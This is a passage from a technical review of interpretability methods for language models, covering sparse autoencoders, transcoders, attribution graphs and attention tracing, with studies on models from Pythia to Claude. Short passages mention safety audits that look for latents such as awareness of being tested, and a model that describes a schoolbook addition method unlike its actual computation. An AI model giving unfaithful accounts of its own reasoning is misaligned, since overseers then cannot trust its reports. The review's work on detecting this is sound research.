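| The number 5, with weaker activation for personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

These examples are more typical than the striking ones that studies put in their introductions. The second description is worse than having none, and the fourth has the highest score but covers two unrelated things.

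A description that is too broad can also score well, for the same reason as in the random-text test of the Colorado neuron. Gao and colleagues mention that the description "stop" scored well for a unit that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". They expect this problem to get worse in larger SAEs, whose latents are more specific. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend testing descriptions on near misses, which here would be sentences that contain "stop" without "don't" or "can't".

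A latent's description should also match its effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues gave a model the description of a latent or neuron and asked whether that latent or neuron would make a given next token more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Steering tests the effect directly. The experimenter fixes a latent at a chosen value, often several times higher than it ever reaches in ordinary text, and lets the model continue. Simply replacing the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction would be a poor test, because the reconstruction is imperfect and its errors would affect the output too. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change:

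$$x'=x+\sum_i\big(f_i'-f_i\big)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i'$ is the new value of latent $i$. If the output changes as the latent's name predicts, the direction can influence the model in that way. But the model may not use the direction that way on ordinary text, so Lamsiyah and colleagues treat claims about a latent's meaning, its usefulness for control and its role in the model's computation as separate.

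### From toy data to GPT-4

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report, showed that an SAE with an L1 penalty could recover the known features used to generate artificial data. Researchers then applied SAEs to small language models and, less than a year later, to commercial ones.

| Study | Model | Activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Mainly the residual stream | Twice the number of dimensions in the main comparison |
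| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | A one-layer Transformer | 512 MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five sixths of the way up | 16 million |

Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with random directions, with single dimensions of the residual stream, and with two standard statistical methods for finding directions. The latents had clearly higher description scores in the early layers. By layer 4, one of the statistical methods scored about as well, and in the last layer the latents had almost no advantage. Some of this decline may be due to the scoring, since latents in late layers are often easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the describing model was not given.

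One of their latents activates on some apostrophes. Removing it lowered the model's score for the token "s", which follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives, more than for any other token. Other latents activate on the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't".

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. At high activations the share is 98%. Removing the latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic. The latent often fails to activate on the prefix "al-", but a second latent activates in exactly those places. No neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way, and the one with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When Bricken and colleagues trained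 a second Transformer from a different random start, its SAE had a latent whose activations correlated with those of the original Arabic latent at 0.91.

Such a latent might reflect the text and not the model, since Arabic letters would stand out in almost any network. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They also replaced the MLP neurons' activations with the reconstruction from the first SAE's 4,096 latents, which kept 79% of the MLP block's contribution to the model's predictions.

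### Latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and this latent had the highest average activation each time. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although they trained the SAE only on text. When they fixed the latent at 10 times its maximum activation,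 the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

A second latent was much harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. It activated on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it doesn't represent Python or typos in general. It also responded to division by zero and to adding a string to a number. When they raised its activation while the model read a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the result that the program would have produced without the bug.

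Another latent activates on the names of functions that add numbers. It activates on the name "bar" if that function adds, but not if it multiplies. It also activates if "bar" only calls another function that adds. Raising its activation led the model to give 3 as the result of a program that multiplies 1 by 2.

Templeton and colleagues selected these examples. They also used automated descriptions to compare 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and the latents were considerably easier to interpret. Cammarata's later audits suggest that the tools of 2024 made neurons look less interpretable than they are, so the real gap may be smaller. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so most latents were not just copies of neurons.

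The list of latents was also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. About 65% of that SAE's latents were dead (they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens), which left about 12 million in use. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the text. As a rough rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion live latents. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other latents. For example, latents for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together pick out New York City.

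### GPT-4 and after

Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents by starting training with each latent's detecting vector equal to its output direction, and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct some of the remaining error. Only 7% of their 16 million latents were dead.

Gao and colleagues also proposed a stricter measure of how much an SAE captures. They estimated the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE's reconstruction in place. For their largest SAE, this was 10% of what GPT-4 had needed. Earlier studies had compared the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the same SAE kept 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, but zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. Gao and colleagues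 added that many of the latents' activations on random text did not yet fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4.

By 2026, researchers at Anthropic were using SAEs in safety audits. Auditors usually start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look for the latents that were active (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). These latents may suggest a more general tendency, such as distress or an awareness of being tested, and the auditors can then search other transcripts for them.

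An SAE can produce too many activations to read easily. If 100 latents are active on each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens produces 100,000 activations, many of them about punctuation or particular words. Der and colleagues tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and training an SAE on the averages, which leaves only 100 activations to read. In one test, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the top latent of the SAE trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

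They then asked another model to identify which of ten turns a set of active latents came from. It succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one, whose latents often reveal particular words. But when asked which set of latents described the turn more completely, it chose the averaged SAE's 77% of the time. Der and colleagues present this as preliminary work, and an AI judge's choices don't show that auditors would find more problems using the averaged latents.

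### How an SAE differs from a probe

An SAE latent computes the same kind of score as a linear probe, $w\cdot x+b$, and sets it to zero if it is negative. A probe learns $w$ from examples that a person has labelled, so the person has to decide in advance what to look for. An SAE learns thousands or millions of such vectors at once without labels, so people or other models have to work out afterwards what each one detects.

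To find out whether the activation at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" encodes a plural subject, a researcher should train a probe, which tests for that property directly. An SAE might have one latent for plural subjects, several that each cover some of them, or none. Even if the SAE had none, the model might still represent number, just as Claude 3 Sonnet could name London boroughs for which its SAE had no latent.

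An SAE is more useful when researchers don't know which features to look for. Before seeing the code-error latent, they would probably not have collected labelled examples of programming errors that included misspelled variables and division by zero but excluded typos in English. In its subtitle, *Position* (2025) recommends using SAEs to "discover unknowns".

The two methods also go wrong in different ways. A probe can learn the task from its labels and seem to find a property that the model hardly represents. An SAE is trained without labels, so it avoids this error, but it favors whatever is frequent and easy to encode, and the person or model that names a latent may misname it. Researchers can use one method to check the other. Gao and colleagues took 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text, and looked for the single latent that best predicted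 each answer. An auditor who finds a suspicious latent can also collect labelled examples of what it seems to detect and train a probe on them.

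## Can features be joined into an account of a computation?

Suppose that a model predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and that SAEs trained on several of its layers produce two relevant latents. One activates on plural nouns such as "keys", and the other activates at "cabinet" and makes plural verbs more likely. Researchers can't tell from this whether the first latent activates the second, or whether the model predicts "are" for some other reason. To find out, they have to measure how the latents affect one another and the output.

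### Latents that carry the number of the subject

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for subject-verb agreement in the small GPT-type model Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention and MLP block and on the residual stream at every layer. They could then write each activation as an exact sum:

$$x=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+\varepsilon(x)$$

The first two terms are the SAE's reconstruction, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, which made up 1% to 15% of the variance. Because the sum is exact, researchers can treat the latents and the errors as parts of the model and change them one at a time.

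The test sentences came in pairs that differed only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". To measure a latent's effect, we run the model on the singular sentence but give that latent the value it has in the plural one, and see how much $m$ changes. This is activation patching applied to a single latent. It needs a separate run for every latent at every token, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from slopes:

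$$\text{effect}_i\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i^{\text{plural}}-f_i^{\text{singular}}\big)$$

If a latent is 0 in the singular sentence and 3 in the plural one, and $m$ rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 1.2. Two forward runs and one backward pass give this estimate for all latents. The method assumes that the slope is constant between the two values. This made the estimates too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers used slopes at ten points between the values. They estimated the effects of connections between latents in a similar way, and kept only the latents, errors and connections with large effects.

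They then tested each circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value. On their scale, a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit gives the correct verb as large an advantage as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything averaged. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. (Arora and colleagues later managed with about a hundred neurons in their test of agreement.) The comparison with neurons favors the latents, because each error term is a whole vector containing everything the SAE missed. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

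Marks and colleagues labeled one circuit by hand, for sentences that start like "The athlete that the managers like", where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. The circuit has two pathways. In the first, latents detect whether "athlete" is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. In the second, latents that detect the boundaries of clauses and prepositional phrases help move this information to the end of the relative clause. The circuit for prepositional phrases, which would handle "The keys to the cabinet", overlapped considerably with this one.

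This answer to how "keys" affects the verb is appealing but partial. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted have a faithfulness of only 0.21. The researchers set a high threshold to keep the number of parts small enough to label, which left 86.

An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using texts in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. After a person inspected the classifier's circuit and removed the latents that seemed irrelevant to the task, its accuracy on profession rose to 88.5% and its match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

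### Imitating an MLP block

A connection between SAE latents on either side of an MLP block passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the connection's strength depends on the text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one text. This one case does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

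Their solution was the transcoder, which has the same structure as an SAE but receives the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

$$L=\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

Each latent detects a pattern in what enters the block and adds a fixed vector to what leaves it. The latents can therefore stand in for the block's neurons. If latent $s$ writes in the direction $d_s$ and latent $t$ in a later layer reads with the vector $w_t$, the direct effect of $s$ on $t$ at the same token is

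$$f_s(x)\,(d_s\cdot w_t)$$

Only the first factor depends on the text. The second is fixed by the trained weights, so researchers can study a connection without looking at examples. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to find which tokens directly activate a latent in the first layer of GPT-2. The tokens that activated it most strongly were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, mainly Polish.

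Transcoder latents seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. In a blind comparison of 50 of each, researchers found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested whether the two methods recover the right directions. They trained a small language model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block activate at a time. These neurons were mostly interpretable, so the researchers could treat their output vectors as the correct directions. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest direction found was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The test favors transcoders, because the model's MLP blocks have the same form as a transcoder.

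Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the design across layers. A latent in their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ contains the vectors they write to layer $\ell$.

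Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanations. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen latents. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. But if the original model strengthens the signal step by step, the shorter explanation omits this.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model produces one token after one particular text. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly answers "Austin" when prompted to fill in the capital of the state containing Dallas.

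The first step is to replace all of the model's MLP blocks with the cross-layer transcoder, which gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. For their 18-layer research model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded the easiest cases.

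A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, so the second step is to correct it for the prompt being studied. At every layer and token, the researchers add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that it does so only on that prompt, because the errors are specific to it. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

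The third step is to freeze the attention weights, along with the divisors used in normalization, at the values they had in the original run. Information still moves between tokens, but the amounts are now fixed. All the remaining operations between one latent and the next are additions and multiplications by constants, so the input to each latent is a sum of separate contributions. The contribution of node $s$ to node $t$ is

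$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every direct route from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and through attention heads. Suppose that a "Texas" latent has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a latent that promotes "Austin", that a "say a capital" latent has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, and that an error node contributes −0.2. The total is $1.0+1.2-0.2=2.0$, and the "Austin" latent activates if this exceeds its threshold. We can see how much each source contributed, though not what lies behind the error node, since nothing in the graph leads into it.

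Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each connection and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another over routes of every length is

$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\dots=(I-N)^{-1}-I$$

If "Dallas" provides half of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" provides 0.4 of the input to "Austin", the route through "Texas" adds $0.5\times0.4=0.2$ to the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin". The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then drop the weakest connections. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections.

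Researchers still have to label the remaining latents by hand and group similar ones, such as several that respond to Texas in different contexts. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and they test it by changing the groups' activations in that model.

### Three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, the word "capital" activates latents that promote the name of a capital, and the two paths together promote "Austin". A more direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model therefore seems to compute the state first, while also using a shortcut.

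Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" ones but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model produced other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents, which they had found by running a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this. Some swaps to places that are not US states also worked but needed stronger activations.

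The second case is a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model predicts one token at a time, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active in the graph at the line break, before the second line begins. They contribute to the final word and also to the earlier choice of "like".

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these latents and activated one for "green" instead, testing one token position at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that the line could end in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. This is stronger evidence of planning than a probe that predicts a later word, because changing the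 latents changed what the model wrote. But they found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack latents for many of the words.

The third case is addition. For "36+59=", the graph contains parallel paths that together produce 95. In one, latents for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a latent for a sum near 92, which gives the approximate size of the answer. In another, a latent for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a latent for sums ending in 5, which gives the last digit.

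Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When the latents for "ends in 9" were suppressed instead, it answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the calculation would fail, but not the exact answer. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98, since 9 + 9 = 18, but it would have given 92 in the second case.

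The same latent for adding 6 and 9 also activates in unexpected places, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, so the model has to predict 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latent with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This suggests the latent performs a general step rather than just recognizing arithmetic problems.

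When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, but nothing in the graph resembles that method. The model learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned to do addition separately. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses attribution graphs to detect such mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation.

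### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model does. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, with 235 latents active per token on average. The errors can hide almost all of the computation on an unusual prompt. When someone requested malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

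Graphs made with separate transcoders for each layer lose more of the input's influence to errors than graphs made with a cross-layer transcoder. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score, the share of the input's influence that reaches the output without passing through an error node, of 61% for the cross-layer graph and 37% for the per-layer one. The completeness score, which gives partial credit for each step, was almost the same for both graphs (0.80 and 0.78). The per-layer graph's longer chains probably account for much of the difference in replacement score. If 80% of the input at each step comes from nodes other than errors, a chain of two steps retains 64% of the influence and a chain of four retains 41%.

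The interventions are also a weaker test than they appear. If the graph shows a direct connection from one latent to another, suppressing the first will almost certainly weaken the second, because the experimenters hold attention fixed and the connection is a product of weights. The informative results are the effects further along, especially on the output. To get clear effects, the researchers often had to set latents to negative values instead of zero, and they usually chose the range of layers where the intervention worked best.

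Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. They ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, and the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. They also made the same changes in the original model and in its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are thus a fairly good guide to nearby effects but a much worse one to distant effects.

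The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" latents were off, but a standard graph doesn't show them. Lindsey and colleagues warn that, for this and other reasons, failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

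### Explaining where a head attends

Because attention is frozen, the graph cannot explain why a head attends to one token and not another, which is sometimes all that needs explaining. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show how the model found it. The much older analysis of induction heads explains more about this step. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph shows that the model chose B because of the token "B", but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

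Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part. An attention score is a product of the activations at two tokens, so if each activation is a sum of latents, the score is a sum over pairs of them:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j}f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\;d_i^{T}W_{QK}\,d_j+\text{terms for constants and errors}$$

Here $x_q$ is the activation at the token the head attends from, $x_k$ is the activation at a token it might attend to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each pair of latents contributes separately, and researchers can list the largest contributions. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, to find out which heads to examine.

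For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from what these heads read at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" latents, and moving those latents to another option changed the model's choice. Error nodes hid the earlier steps, so it remained unclear how the model had identified the correct answer.

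They also found something unexpected when they asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads responded when the color and the fruit matched, and others when they did not. The model did not seem to recall the banana's color and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads appeared to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a related kind of matching in poetry, where an induction head links "gleam" to "dream" by sound rather than by identical tokens.

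These graphs use SAEs on the residual stream, because chains of several attention heads between transcoder latents are too numerous to separate. As a result, steps through MLP blocks are no longer linear, and the connections may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. The method also explains each attention score separately, although the softmax makes the attention to each token depend on the scores of all the others. A head may therefore attend to one token mainly because the other scores are low.

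Another approach is to make attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that leaves a model with fewer active connections between tokens. Ordinary GPT-2 needed 3.4 times as many heads and 16.1 times as many pairs of tokens as the retrained model to account for 90% of a typical connection in an attribution graph. However, the graph describes the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original. A team at Fudan University instead built replacements for both attention and MLP blocks. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone create such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

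### Newer tests and uses

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *Circuit-Tracer*, a software library for finding circuits. Researchers have since applied attribution graphs to models other than Anthropic's. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends them to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text, although human experts still had to derive the final circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses transcoders to trace circuits in image-generating models.

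These methods are hard to compare. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a transcoder that divides a fixed number of active latents among the layers as needed, instead of giving each layer the same number. With 360 active latents per token, its replacement score was 0.04 higher than the score of the version with a fixed number per layer. But a JumpReLU transcoder had the second-highest score despite the worst reconstruction of the four designs tested, because it used 452 latents. A high score can therefore come partly from a larger graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for testing the whole replacement model against the original, without error nodes to correct it, since a full explanation should work on its own.

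Connections can also help explain individual latents. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, studied two latents that both seemed to represent "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the color of grass from green to red, but suppressing the other did not. The second was connected mainly to latents for color codes in software, and suppressing it changed the model's answer to a question about the code for green.

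They then collected ten groups of similar-looking latents and had another model rank the candidates in each group. Only one latent per group affected the answer to a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking would give 0.5, the model scored 0.457 given only the texts that activated each latent most strongly. Adding the tokens that each latent promotes and its connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355, but the model still often failed to pick the right latent.

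Attribution graphs can also start from a linear probe's score instead of the next token's. Both scores are weighted sums, so researchers can trace their sources in the same way. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) calls this concept-targeted attribution. For a probe that predicts the subject's number at "cabinet", the graph would show which latents made the plural detectable there. A second graph, starting from the model's score for "are", could show whether the same latents contributed to the verb choice.

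## Are the features parts of the model or products of the method?

An attribution graph describes a model only if its latents correspond to something the model computes with. But an SAE produces latents for any set of activations, even one with no natural parts, so a latent may reflect the training text or the SAE's settings more than the model. Researchers have tested this by measuring what SAEs miss, comparing SAEs with one another, and training SAEs on the activations of untrained networks.

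### What the reconstruction leaves out

When GPT-4 ran on reconstructions from Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq, writing on an interpretability forum, guesses that most other SAEs leave the equivalent of 1% to 10% of the original compute, or less, but many papers omit the figures needed for the conversion. Studying circuits also requires inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which may worsen the predictions further.

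Many papers instead report "loss recovered", the more flattering comparison with zeroed activations. A reply to Bushnaq puts numbers on the problem. Suppose that a model's loss is 2, that inserting the SAE raises it to 3, and that setting the residual stream to zero raises it to 13. The loss recovered is then

$$\frac{13-3}{13-2}=91\%$$

But lowering the loss from 3 to 2 takes far more training than the earlier steps, so a model with a loss of 3 may have lost most of what its training achieved. The SAE may also have missed many features, since, as Bushnaq points out, an SAE could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by just a fraction of a unit.

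Larger SAEs reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues predicted their SAEs' error much better when they assumed that, for a given number of active latents, some error would remain however many latents they added in total. They suggest that activations may contain noise or some other kind of structure. Larger language models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the latents are the model's own units, since an SAE with enough latents can reproduce any activation. In an informal experiment, StefanHex grouped similar activations and replaced each one with its group's average. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs do, although the method isn't designed to find features. StefanHex doesn't consider the result evidence for or against SAEs.

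### General latents that stop being general

The latents researchers find also depend on the size of the SAE. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of a "math" latent that may split into "algebra" and "geometry" in a larger SAE. The general latent may disappear or develop gaps, so splitting is not always a harmless gain in detail.

These gaps are called absorption. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by the direction (1,0) and the word "short" by (0,1), so that its activation at "short" is (1,1). An SAE whose latents have these two directions must activate both to reconstruct this activation. If the second latent has the direction (1,1) instead, that latent alone can reconstruct it, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The "starts with S" latent then activates on "snake" and "silver" but not on "short". The SAE doesn't need a spare latent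 to merge the two properties here, because "short" always starts with S. It needed one in the earlier red triangle example because triangles also come in other colors.

Information about the first letter is still in the reconstruction, as part of the "short" latent's direction. But a researcher who reads only the list of active latents would conclude that the model had not encoded it. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive latent as evidence that information is absent. An auditor could make the same mistake with an inactive "deception" latent if some common form of deception had its own latent.

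In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on Google's gemini-embedding-2. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent activated on 88% to 100% of the examples beginning with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the most general "a" latent still activated on every "ah" example, but on only 24% of those with "ab", 34% with "ap" and 39% with "as". Three specialized latents activated on most of the remaining examples instead.

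### Two SAEs, two sets of latents

If SAEs found the model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if the two latents' detecting vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their output directions did too.

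Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, and compared their latents. Two SAEs trained on one block of Pythia shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia block, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in a second SAE had almost nothing in common with it. The overlap was smaller for SAEs with more latents, and smaller for TopK SAEs than for those trained with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

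The disagreement matters less if it only affects unimportant latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar direction. On average, about 75% did, a higher share than in the earlier study, perhaps partly because these SAEs were smaller. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

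Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable latents were active less often, and mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Their directions were not random, since they filled much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE mostly from stable latents, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations almost as well as before.

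*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tests whether SAEs miss latents and whether the latents they find can be broken down further. When latents from a larger SAE were moved into a smaller one, some could replace existing latents, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Training a second SAE on the latent directions of the first showed that many of these directions are combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. Larger SAEs are therefore more complete, but their latents are not necessarily basic units.

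The evidence that small SAEs are incomplete is hard to dispute. The argument about basic units is weaker. The decomposition also works in the other direction, so being able to write one latent as a mixture of others doesn't show which are more basic. Peng and colleagues took a latent from a 4,096-latent SAE that responded to anything about "transform" and wrote its direction as a mixture of latents from a much larger SAE, including ones for the word itself, the *Transformers* films and toys, and electrical transformers.

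### Features that are not single directions

An SAE assumes that each feature has one direction and is active to a greater or lesser degree. The days of the week may not fit this assumption, because some language models arrange them in a circle. If Monday is at 0 degrees, each further day adds $360/7$, or about 51 degrees, and the position of day $k$ is

$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big)$$

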